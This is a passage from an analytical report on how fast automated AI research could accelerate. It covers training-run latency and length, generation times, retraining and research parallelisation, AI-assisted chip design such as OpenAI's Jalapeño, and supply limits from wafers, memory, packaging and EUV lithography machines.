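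Latency is therefore a distant limit. At 4.3 milliseconds a step, the 154-day example would take 16 hours, if anyone had enough chips and could keep them supplied with data. Utilisation would start to fall much sooner. Epoch AI puts that point at 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which training runs would reach in two to three years if they grew four- to fivefold a year from 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI calculates that with the faster growth in batch size that Zhang and colleagues found, the fall in utilisation would come at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. That is well above the largest run expected by 2030. Current training practice has the opposite effect. The latency wall limits how many tokens fit into three months, and a sparse model trained on 240 tokens per active parameter reaches that limit with a twelfth of the compute, if batch size and depth stay the same. Larger batches would partly offset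 this reduction.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that better connections between chips could extend the limits by at most two orders of magnitude. Latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of chip performance. Changes to the training method, which are mostly design work, have more potential. Automated researchers might find ways to use larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers that perform as well as deep ones. Epoch AI found surprisingly little published research on how depth affects performance, so it is unclear how much a shallower model would lose.

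### Long attempts in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which usually follows pre-training, adds more waiting, because each round of attempts starts from what the model learned in the previous one. Chips can run thousands of attempts in parallel, but the model writes each attempt one token at a time, because every token depends on those before it.

These waits grow with the length of the task. Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as one day of a researcher's work. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, an attempt of that length takes 83 minutes, so 1,000 attempts run one after another take 58 days. If each attempt also includes an eight-hour experiment, they take more than a year.

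Developers can start new attempts before the slowest ones finish, although the model then learns partly from attempts made by an older version of itself. They can also run more attempts in each round and use fewer rounds, but this has diminishing returns, as with large batches. Faster chips and smaller models would shorten the time spent writing but not the time spent running experiments. Since developers want models to handle longer projects, this part of training could take more calendar time even as pre-training gets shorter. Frontier developers rarely disclose how many rounds they use, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

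### How long developers choose to train

In 2017, the first transformer trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs. The largest Llama 3.1 model trained for 72 days on about 16,000 GPUs. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs had become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Chan and colleagues say they can now take three months or more.

Developers have a reason to stop well short of the physical limits. A run that starts later can use better algorithms and chips, so a very long run produces a worse model than a shorter one that finishes on the same day. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) puts the longest worthwhile run at 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI's newer estimate is about nine months, which frontier runs would reach around 2027 if the trend toward longer runs continued.

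The nine-month figure assumes that the effective compute a developer gets from each day of training is set by when the run starts, and grows by a factor of g for each year the developer waits. For a fixed finishing date, the best run length is then 1/ln(g) years. Epoch AI uses annual gains of 3-fold in algorithms and 1.35-fold in chip performance per dollar, which makes g about 4 and the best run length 8.6 months. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop lengthening, developers will need to add chips faster to keep up the pace.

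Faster design work would make the optimal training run shorter. The formula would give 4.6 months if algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, and six weeks if their efficiency doubled every month. A developer would accept less computation in each run to avoid finishing with outdated methods. The length of a run therefore depends partly on the speed of progress, as well as limiting it.

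### Why generation time matters

Generation time is the time between one AI system and the improved successor that replaces it in research. Ord argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it. The growth equation that gives infinite efficiency within 22 months at r = 1.5 has no such delay. If each generation took three months, only seven would fit into those 22 months, and each would improve on the last by a finite amount, so efficiency would stay finite.

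Ord proves a general version of this. A vertical asymptote is a date before which capability passes every finite level. Progress heads towards one only if capability grows without limit over successive generations and generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. If generation times shrink too slowly, even enormous improvements cannot produce an asymptote.

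Two hypothetical AI systems both start with a capability of 2. The first squares its capability in each generation, but every generation takes three months. The second adds 1 in each generation, but its first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before.

| Generation | First system: month finished | First system: capability | Second system: month finished | Second system: capability |
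|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 256 | 5.25 | 5 |
| 4 | 12 | 65,536 | 5.63 | 6 |
| 5 | 15 | 4.3 billion | 5.81 | 7 |
| 10 | 30 | about 10^308 | 5.99 | 12 |

The first system's capability grows faster than any exponential but is finite on every date. The second system seems weak after ten generations, but it completes infinitely many generations by the end of month six, so its capability passes every finite number before then.

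Generation times can approach zero without producing an asymptote, a finite date by which infinitely many generations would be complete. If generations took 3 months, then 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 and so on, a thousand would take about 22 months and a million about 43, and the total would keep rising without limit.

In continuous equations, growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote is rare, though the A log A equation produces it. When each cycle of the loop takes some time, called the generation time, such growth becomes the normal result of accelerating progress, because the generation time is very unlikely to shrink to zero. Ord thinks it plausible that automation would first shorten the generation time, speeding up growth, and that progress would then settle into a fast exponential before levelling off.

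A minimum generation time is weaker protection than it may sound. If every generation is twice as efficient as the last, efficiency doubles each year with one generation a year, but grows 4,096-fold a year with one a month. How short a generation can become matters much more than whether the curve has an asymptote. Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning with checked answers.

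### Improving models without starting again

Developers can benefit from some ideas without training a new model from scratch, by repeatedly fine-tuning an existing one, giving it better tools or making it cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues list repeated post-training as a possible way around long training runs, but say it is unclear how much it can achieve. Ord expects the fastest improvement loops to stop producing gains first. For example, an AI agent could redesign the software around it every few seconds, but it would probably soon stop finding improvements if the underlying model stayed the same.

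Developers can also use more efficient algorithms to shorten full training runs. If training becomes twice as efficient, an equally capable model takes half the time to train. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough note, bases its main argument on this.

Its central assumption is that once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of research doubles. If the developer uses all five doublings to train more capable models, training runs don't get shorter. The developer can use a sixth doubling to halve the length of a run, and the whole cycle then takes half as long. Retraining therefore delays each doubling of the pace by about 20% but does not stop the acceleration.

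Retraining causes a proportionally larger delay if progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. Chan and colleagues' average values for the growth equation imply that the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of efficiency. Retraining adds the equivalent of one more doubling, which brings the total to 3.6, a delay of almost 40%. If the pace doubled after a single doubling of efficiency, retraining would double the time required.

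Forethought also simulated what happens if AI takes over the research suddenly, while training runs are still long. The table gives the number of months until the simulated efficiency becomes infinite, at which point the model breaks down.

| Efficiency doublings before the pace doubles | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
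| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

If the start is sudden, retraining is a much bigger obstacle, and 100-day runs cause a roughly threefold delay. The gradual version seems more realistic because AI's share of research has been rising for more than a year. Developers would also have good reason to shorten their runs as progress sped up. In the simulation, algorithmic efficiency initially doubles about once a month, and at that rate the best run length is six weeks rather than 100 days.

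However, the simulation uses half of the chips to keep training one existing model instead of starting each model from scratch, so better methods raise that model's capability continuously. Capability can therefore still become infinite, which Ord's theorem would rule out if each generation needed a separate run of some minimum length. Moving half the chips away from research may also account for part of the delay.

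Both versions assume that developers can keep shortening training runs, which depends on where the efficiency comes from. A method that learns as much from half the text needs fewer steps, but one that halves the arithmetic for each token needs just as many. Each step then has to take half as long, and waiting for data takes up a larger share of it. In the 154-day example, steps could still get much shorter, because they take one second each, more than 200 times the latency limit. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if training does not parallelise well enough.

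### Research that has to wait for results

Shorter training runs would not shorten the research done between them. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) shows why a laboratory could not try every idea at once and keep the best, however many chips it had. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Researchers therefore have to use what they have already learned to choose what to try next, so they have to run experiments in sequence.

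A million automated researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work. They could coordinate better than people in some ways, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. But copies of one model tend to miss the same things. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

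The crowding exponent λ in the standard growth equation allows for some of this. But each further doubling of the researchers still raises the pace by the same proportion, so enough of them could achieve any speed. Trammell argues that there is instead a ceiling at any given time, set by the tools for dividing work and combining the results. Better simulators and better ways to manage teams of AI agents would raise it. Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends partly on how fast these tools improve:

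- If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard prediction holds.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once and the acceleration ends.

We cannot tell these cases apart using historical estimates of r, because no laboratory has ever had millions of researchers. If r is below 1, the feedback fades in every case, but a value above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion.

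Trammell expects that automated research would still probably produce one, and he notes that AI researchers could become more able as well as more numerous. He proposes an experiment that laboratories could run now, in which larger and larger groups of AI agents get the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work would give a first estimate of the ceiling, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the ceiling can rise.

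## Designing chips faster: what it speeds up and what it leaves

Chip development also happens in sequence. A factory cannot start making a chip until engineers have finished the design, and nobody can test the chip until the factory has made it. Instant design would therefore shorten the wait for new chips only by the time that design now takes.

### From specification to working rack

The design of an AI accelerator, a chip built for AI computation, begins with an architecture, which sets the number of arithmetic units, the amount of memory and the routes that data take between them. Engineers then write the chip's logic in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuits do in each clock cycle. During verification, they simulate this logic to find errors, because an error that reaches the factory can delay the chip by months. Physical layout then gives every transistor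 and wire a position on the silicon. At tape-out, engineers hand the finished design over to the factory. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and can cost more than $500 million to develop, according to Fortune (2026).

The factory then makes photomasks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip, and uses them to print circuits on silicon discs called wafers. Packaging joins the processor to its memory. The first chips are engineering samples, which go through qualification with the customer before mass production starts (The Korea Times, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*, 2026). Finally, technicians build the chips into racks and connect them to power, cooling and a network.

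Architecture, logic, verification, physical layout and packaging qualification normally take at least a few months each, according to *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum Group. Companies rarely publish more exact figures for single steps. The best public dates are for Jalapeño, the first chip OpenAI designed for itself. OpenAI built it to run finished models (inference), and Broadcom, an established chip company, helped with the physical design and manufacturing. Work began in mid-2024 and reached tape-out, when the finished design is sent to the factory, in November 2025, according to Shan, Xie and Nanos's *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026). The first chips came back in May 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026).

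| Stage | Kind of work | Time for Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and architecture | Thinking | about 7 months |
| Logic, verification and physical layout | Thinking, plus computer time for simulations | 9 months, to November 2025 |
| Masks, wafers and packaging of the first samples | Manufacturing | about 6 months, to May 2026 |
| Testing and programming real chips | Thinking and physical tests | 3 months by late August 2026, and unfinished |
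| First systems in data centres | Installation | planned by the end of 2026 |
| Volume production | Manufacturing | during 2027, mostly late in the year |

### What AI does in chip design now

Cadence and Synopsys, two leading makers of chip-design software, have offered machine-learning tools since the early 2020s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. The early tools searched for layouts that better met the goals engineers had set. Newer ones can write logic code, run a simulation, read the result and try again with little help.

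AlphaChip, which Google researchers began developing in 2018, handles floorplanning, the part of physical layout that decides where a chip's larger components go. A single section of a chip can have millions of parts to place and connect. AlphaChip tries a placement, receives a score based on measures such as wire length and congestion, and improves as it trains on more sections. Its creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, describe the project in *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, one of their investors. AlphaChip cut floorplanning from months to hours, and Google used it in four generations of TPUs, its own AI accelerators.

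Other researchers dispute how good the method is. The Google team reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it took under six hours to produce floorplans at least as good as human experts' designs. A group at the University of California San Diego, including Andrew Kahng, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that an older search technique and a commercial tool often did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the group had skipped the method's central step of practicing on other chip sections and had used far less computing power.

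Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is some evidence that it works, although the account comes from the people who built it. They say the TPU engineers were sceptical at first. Each section of the chip had an owner who took the blame if anything went wrong and would choose AlphaChip's layout only if it beat the existing one on every measure. The dispute matters less for the speed of a whole chip generation, because floorplanning is one part of one stage of chip design.

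Goldie and Mirhoseini now run Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate all of chip design. Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* quotes Goldie's claim that the company's approach cuts two-to-three-year design cycles to weeks. Investors put in $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026). Peddie takes the funding as a sign that the company has something of value, but investors often fund companies for their prospects, and he mentions no chip that Ricursive has designed in weeks.

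Jalapeño is better evidence because a factory has made it. OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June and said it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which the company believed was a record for an advanced chip. It also said its models had sped up parts of the work. The team averaged fewer than 100 people. They wrote some components in a form close to ordinary programming code, which language models handle well, and software converted that code into a circuit description. By the end of the project, OpenAI's latest internal models could edit the circuit description directly. AI-assisted versions of three small arithmetic circuits beat the human baselines by 10% to 56% on OpenAI's measures, but the gain was smaller at larger scale. The chip's matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic, took up 10% less area.

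Jalapeño's nine months run from the first RTL code to tape-out, while estimates of the usual time often start from the concept, so comparing the two can overstate the speedup. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) puts the architecture concept in late 2024, before the nine months began. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years as the usual time from concept to tape-out, while Futurum Group considers 18 to 24 months fast. Jalapeño took 16 months from the start of work in mid-2024, which is 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast as a typical project but only 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast as a quick one.

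AI was only one reason the chip was designed quickly. Tom's Hardware noted when the companies announced the chip that Broadcom reuses a lot of logic from one customer's chip to the next. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that the team avoided difficult features such as stacking processors on top of one another, and he stresses the skill of its engineers. The team relied on standard design software for the final checks before tape-out, and Ho sees no real alternative to it. He expects AI to speed up the design of other chips too, but he won't promise that they will take only nine months.

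The start-up Architect Labs claims to have gone further. In August 2026 it announced Redwood, an accelerator that its AI system designed and verified in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. But Tom's Hardware points out that no factory has made Redwood. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture, and its claimed advantage in performance per watt over a small Nvidia device is a projection. Redwood suggests that AI can design the logic of a modest accelerator in weeks, but it does not show that the design would work once manufactured, or that the method would work for a chip as complicated as Jalapeño.

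### How much faster a generation could get

Chip design takes 30 months at the middle of the usual range. After tape-out, the first chips take about another year to reach customers or data centres. Nvidia's latest accelerator, Rubin, taped out in October 2025 and began shipping about 10 months later, and Jalapeño should take about 13 months. At these durations, a chip generation takes 42 months, and instant design would cut it to 12. That would make it 3.5 times as fast, which by Amdahl's law is the most that faster design alone can achieve. If Ricursive cut design to one month, a generation would be 3.2 times as fast.

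A company that works at OpenAI's pace has less to gain. Jalapeño's schedule has 16 months of design and 13 months of other steps, so instant design would make the project at most 2.2 times as fast. Most of the chips will not arrive until the end of 2027, about 25 months after tape-out. If the project is measured to that date, the maximum falls to 1.6 times, although a large part of the wait reflects how quickly factories can increase production.

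The split between thinking and making also doesn't fall exactly at tape-out. Simulations and final checks belong to the design stage, but they take computer time. If they took three months that nobody could remove, the speed-up in the 42-month example would fall from 3.5 to 2.8 times. Some work after tape-out is mostly thought, such as writing software to suit the new chip, which AI is already good at. In one test of attention, a core operation in language models, OpenAI's internal models raised Jalapeño's performance from 0.31% of its theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours, according to Infobae. If faster programming and diagnosis cut the 12 months after tape-out to nine, the speed-up would rise from 3.5 to 4.7 times.

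These figures describe how long one chip takes, but companies can release chips more often by overlapping projects. OpenAI's second chip was approaching tape-out before the first had entered service, and a third was in development. But engineers who start a chip before its predecessor has come back from the factory have to guess which parts of the older design work. Instant design would let them wait for the test results and send a new design to the factory the same day.

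Companies that can design chips quickly might not want to do so very often. Ho doubts that OpenAI will run fast projects back to back, because the underlying technology will not have improved enough between them. He says a chip only 2% better than the last would not justify replacing a fleet. A fast design team can therefore run out of worthwhile changes and have to wait for memory or manufacturing to improve.

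### What better designs could gain

Because a more specialised accelerator runs fewer kinds of program than a general-purpose one, it can leave out circuits that its work does not need and shorten the routes its data take. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia Blackwell-generation systems on three publicly available models.

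Shan and colleagues watched some of these tests in OpenAI's laboratory but call the comparison somewhat unfair, because Jalapeño's real competitor is Rubin. Jalapeño still produced more output per unit of power than Rubin did in Nvidia's published results, but about the same output per dollar. The Rubin results used a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens at once. Jalapeño's results did not, so its lead could grow. But the tests used short, simple workloads, which are easier to tune for than long agent tasks.

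OpenAI did not design Jalapeño to train models and will keep buying other accelerators for that, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). A better inference chip could still help training indirectly, by taking over customer traffic and freeing other chips. It would also make automated researchers cheaper to run, since their work is inference.

How far engineers can specialise a chip depends on how well they can predict the models it will run. OpenAI chose one balanced chip over separate chips for processing prompts and generating answers, because the mix of the two changes over time. When a chip takes 42 months to go from first idea to first rack, designers have to guess what models will look like that far ahead. If it took 12 months, they could commit to much narrower designs. But faster software research would undo some of this advantage. If algorithms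 changed as much in one year as they now do in three or four, a chip developed in 12 months would fit the models it runs no better than a 42-month chip does now.

Engineers can also speed up chips by using less precise numbers. Multiplying two numbers by hand takes a quarter as many single-digit products if each has half as many digits, and multiplier circuits scale similarly. Jalapeño can perform 3.4 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 13.4 × 10^15 on 4-bit numbers, almost four times as many, using the same 700 watts. This source of gains is nearly used up, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 2-bit number only four. Four bits may already be too few for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

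| Chip | Number format | Peak speed (10^15 operations a second) | Power (watts) | Speed per watt (10^12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 4-bit | 15 | 1,400 | 11 |
| Nvidia Rubin, per processor die | 4-bit | 17.5 | 900 to 1,150 | 15 to 19 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 4-bit | 13.4 | 700 | 19 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 8-bit | 3.4 | 700 | 5 |

Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to scaling found that accelerators' FLOP/s per watt rose 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. Rubin's peak speed per watt is 1.4 to 1.8 times that of Blackwell Ultra, which reached customers about a year earlier. That gain is faster than the old trend, but the comparison covers only two chips, and the ratio depends on which power setting Rubin uses. Comparisons over longer periods can also mix real efficiency gains with gains from switching to less precise numbers.

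Rubin and Jalapeño come from separate companies, but their processors are about the same size and use the same TSMC manufacturing process. At Rubin's lower power setting, their peak speeds per watt are almost identical. Two examples cannot prove much, but they suggest that, at a given precision, the manufacturing process largely determines peak speed per watt. If so, a better design helps mostly by raising utilisation, which cannot exceed 100%.

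### Landauer's limit

Energy per operation has a physical floor. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. Before erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it has one fixed value, so the record of its earlier state must leave the bit as heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

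Jalapeño at full power uses about 5 × 10^−14 joules for each 4-bit operation, or 18 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The true gap is smaller, because an ordinary circuit erases many intermediate bits in each multiplication or addition. Chips also use energy to move data along wires and to keep each signal well above random thermal noise.

Forethought's estimate that chip technology could improve by six orders of magnitude assumes that engineers approach this limit, and only about two of those orders lie within the present paradigm. A millionfold improvement on Jalapeño's 4-bit figure would leave each operation only enough energy to erase 18 bits, so six orders of magnitude looks close to the most that ordinary computing could gain from here. Reversible computing might go further because it avoids erasing information, keeping enough of each intermediate result to run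 the calculation backwards, but nobody has built a competitive accelerator that works this way.

If hardware improves 1.28-fold a year, an improvement of two orders of magnitude would take about 19 years, and six would take about 56. At 1.5-fold a year, two would still take more than a decade. Physical limits would therefore matter within a few years only if automated research made hardware improve much faster than it ever has. The more immediate obstacle is that most of those six orders of magnitude require devices that no factory can yet make.

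### New designs and new manufacturing processes

A new design for an existing production line needs a new set of masks, but the factory can keep its machines and most of its methods, so revisions can be quick. The first samples of the Jalapeño chip came back in May 2026, and by late August a revised version with about 25% better performance per watt was already in the factory. Tom's Hardware remarks that a gain this large might mean the original design had oversights. Automated engineers with unlimited time to check the design might have caught them before the first tape-out.

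Moving a chip design between factories takes extra work because each factory has its own rules for turning logic into physical shapes. Tesla announced in April 2026 that it had taped out its AI5 chip for both Samsung and TSMC. Samsung then had to fit the design to its own process, and The Korea Times reported in July that it had finished. Instant design would remove most of this kind of delay.

A better design can then spread as fast as production lines make chips. If installed capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI expected, each year's new chips add 1.3 times the capacity that existed at the start of the year. If a better design made all of those new chips 50% faster, capacity would grow 2.95-fold that year. The extra growth would fade in later years unless engineers kept finding improvements, and they would eventually find fewer if the manufacturing process stayed the same.

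A new process changes how the factory makes transistors, for example by making them smaller or using different materials. Engineers can simulate parts of the process, but its hundreds of steps affect one another in ways they cannot fully predict. So they run trial wafers, measure the yield (the share of chips that work), adjust the machines and try again. Even a process in commercial use may need more trials and adjustments. According to The Korea Times, the market assumes a yield above 60% for Samsung's newest process, and at 60%, four in ten chips still fail.

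Each trial has to pass through the factory before anyone can learn from it. If that took three months, engineers could complete only four rounds a year, however quickly they analysed the results. They could test many variations in each round, and better simulations would help them choose which to try. But a problem that appears only after they have fixed another one would still need a further round.

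Past investment in hardware research paid for laboratories, prototype machines and trial wafers as well as engineers, which weakens the historical case for very fast hardware progress. Forethought cites data suggesting that each doubling of that investment led to about five doublings of FLOP/s per dollar, which would be more than enough for an accelerating loop. It accepts that doubling the thinking alone would achieve less, but still expects more than one doubling. No one has measured how much of the past progress came from thinking and how much from physical work, and if design became instant, only the physical work would remain expensive.

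## Making the chips: wafers, memory, packaging and lithography machines

Building an AI accelerator takes processors from the most advanced production lines, stacks of fast memory, a package that joins the two, and boards and cables that connect it to other chips. The scarcest of these limits output, so a company with processors for two million accelerators but memory for one million can ship only one million.

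Factories are expanding at almost every step, but demand is growing faster. The chipmakers that buy ASML's machines expect demand for their chips to exceed supply through at least 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

### Leading-edge wafers

TSMC makes the processors for most AI accelerators. The names of its processes, such as 3 nm and 2 nm, identify generations of technology rather than the size of any part. In October 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company had nearly 20 chipmaking and packaging plants in development, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that TSMC used to have only four or five new factory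 buildings under construction at once.

Current accelerators such as Nvidia's Rubin use the 3 nm process. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once capacity reaches a target, but NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026) reports that the company has made an exception for 3 nm. New 3 nm factories should start volume production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and in Japan during 2028. TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027.

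TSMC had finished the building for its Arizona factory by October 2026, but installing and adjusting the machines will take most of another year. Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks chip factories and data centres. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he says a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while a data centre takes less than a year, and Amazon's fastest took eight months. A chip factory approved in late 2026 would therefore add little to chip supply before 2029.

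### High-bandwidth memory

To write each token, an accelerator has to read a large part of the model from memory, so slow memory leaves its arithmetic circuits idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking ordinary memory chips (DRAM) and connecting them to the processor with thousands of wires. The connections have to fit along the processor's edges, where space is limited. By Patel's figures, one stack of the newest HBM takes up 11 to 13 millimetres of edge and transfers about 2.5 terabytes a second. Standard memory in the same space would transfer 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less.

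HBM is fast, but a wafer of it holds only a quarter to a third as many bits as a wafer of standard DRAM. Each gigabyte of HBM made for AI therefore means three or four fewer gigabytes for phones and computers.

Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost no new factories for several years. Patel says prices took about a year to reflect the needs of AI models, and manufacturers took another three to six months to start building. Since a memory factory takes about two years to build, he expects little new floor space before late 2027 or 2028. Meanwhile, the makers are fitting more machines into their existing buildings, and Micron, one of the largest, bought a factory in Taiwan that had been producing older kinds of chip.

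ASML's order book supports this account. According to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company expects its sales to memory makers to rise by more than 75% in 2026, and its chief executive says memory makers plan several very large factories that will open in phases. But part of the increase comes from newer memory that needs more lithography per wafer, so the number of wafers will grow more slowly than ASML's sales.

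### Packaging, boards and optical parts

In TSMC's main packaging process, CoWoS, processors and memory stacks sit side by side on a silicon layer called an interposer, whose fine wiring connects them. In July, Wei called CoWoS capacity extremely tight (Wang, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, 2026). In October, he said it was still short of demand, even though TSMC adds a lot of capacity each year.

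TSMC has not confirmed the figures for its CoWoS packaging capacity, which come from the Taiwanese press and the market. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) gives 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, cites reports of at least 200,000 a month in 2027, which is consistent with those figures. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, but building a wafer factory takes much longer, so packaging should be one of the easier shortages to fix.

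Customers who cannot get CoWoS are turning to other suppliers. Intel's EMIB-T process connects the chips through small silicon bridges inside the package's base instead of a large interposer. TecnoAndroid cites analysts who expect EMIB-T to provide the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028.

Packages are also getting bigger, so doubling the number of wafers will not double the number of accelerators. Package size is measured in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, 26 by 33 millimetres. TSMC now makes 5.5-reticle packages and plans 14-reticle packages for 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026). A wafer holds at most 40% as many 14-reticle packages as 5.5-reticle ones, although each can do more computation.

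Finished packages go onto circuit boards, and optical parts carry data between racks. A shortage of either would stop a rack from shipping, as a shortage of memory would. Patel says that TSMC checks that customers can get enough boards before it promises them wafers, and that many boards come from China, including those of Victory Giant, one of Nvidia's largest suppliers. He does not count boards or optical parts among the main bottlenecks, so the greater risk may be a trade dispute that cuts off supply.

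### From wafers to gigawatts

Companies usually state the size of AI data centres in gigawatts of electrical power. A Rubin accelerator has two processor dies (single pieces of silicon) that use 900 to 1,150 watts each, so one gigawatt could power at most 430,000 to 560,000 accelerators. The real number is lower because cooling, networking and other processors also use power.

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. He gives no figure for packaging, but about nine packages of 5.5 reticles fit on a wafer. If each package uses 2 kilowatts, a gigawatt takes roughly 56,000 packaging wafers.

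| Step | Wafers per gigawatt | Monthly capacity | Gigawatts a year if all of it went to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm processors | 55,000 | 150,000 (illustrative) | 33 |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 1 million (illustrative) | 71 |
| CoWoS, end of 2026 | about 56,000 | 130,000 | 28 |
| CoWoS, end of 2028 | about 56,000 | 260,000 | 56 |

Patel's interviewer chose the 3 nm capacity as a round number for the sake of argument, and Patel thinks memory makers may reach a million DRAM wafers a month. The packaging rows count only the accelerators' power, so whole data centres would need somewhat more. For comparison, Patel expected American data centres to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. The estimates are too rough to show which step limits production most, but they suggest that processors and packaging could each support a few tens of gigawatts a year and that neither has much spare capacity.

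Patel's figure for 3 nm wafers per gigawatt may be too high. No die can be larger than one reticle, and about 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer. If a gigawatt powered only Rubin dies at 900 watts each, it could run 1.1 million of them, which would take fewer than 19,000 wafers if every die worked. Patel's figure leaves another 36,000 wafers for defective dies and for the other 3 nm chips in a rack, such as central processors and network switches, which is possible but seems high.

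### The limit from lithography machines

Factories print the finest layers of a chip with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes the machines. Patel argues that they will become the main limit on AI chips by 2028 or 2029. A 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, and about 20 of them need EUV. His sum for one gigawatt of Rubin systems is:

- 3 nm wafers: 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million EUV passes.
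- 5 nm and memory wafers: about 0.9 million passes, or roughly five per wafer.
- Total: about 2 million passes.

He assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and is available 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = about 590,000 passes a year

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. He counts 250 to 300 EUV machines already in factories at the start of 2026 and adds 70 for 2026, 80 for 2027 and more each year, rising to about 100 for 2030. That makes about 700 machines by the end of the decade, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

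The next table changes one of his inputs at a time. Without his rounding, the starting point is 207 gigawatts.

| Assumption | Gigawatts a year in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Patel's inputs | 207 |
| 780 machines instead of 700 | 231 |
| Only half of the machines' time goes to AI | 103 |
| Half as many 3 nm wafers per gigawatt | 285 |
| 150 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 414 |
| 230 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 635 |

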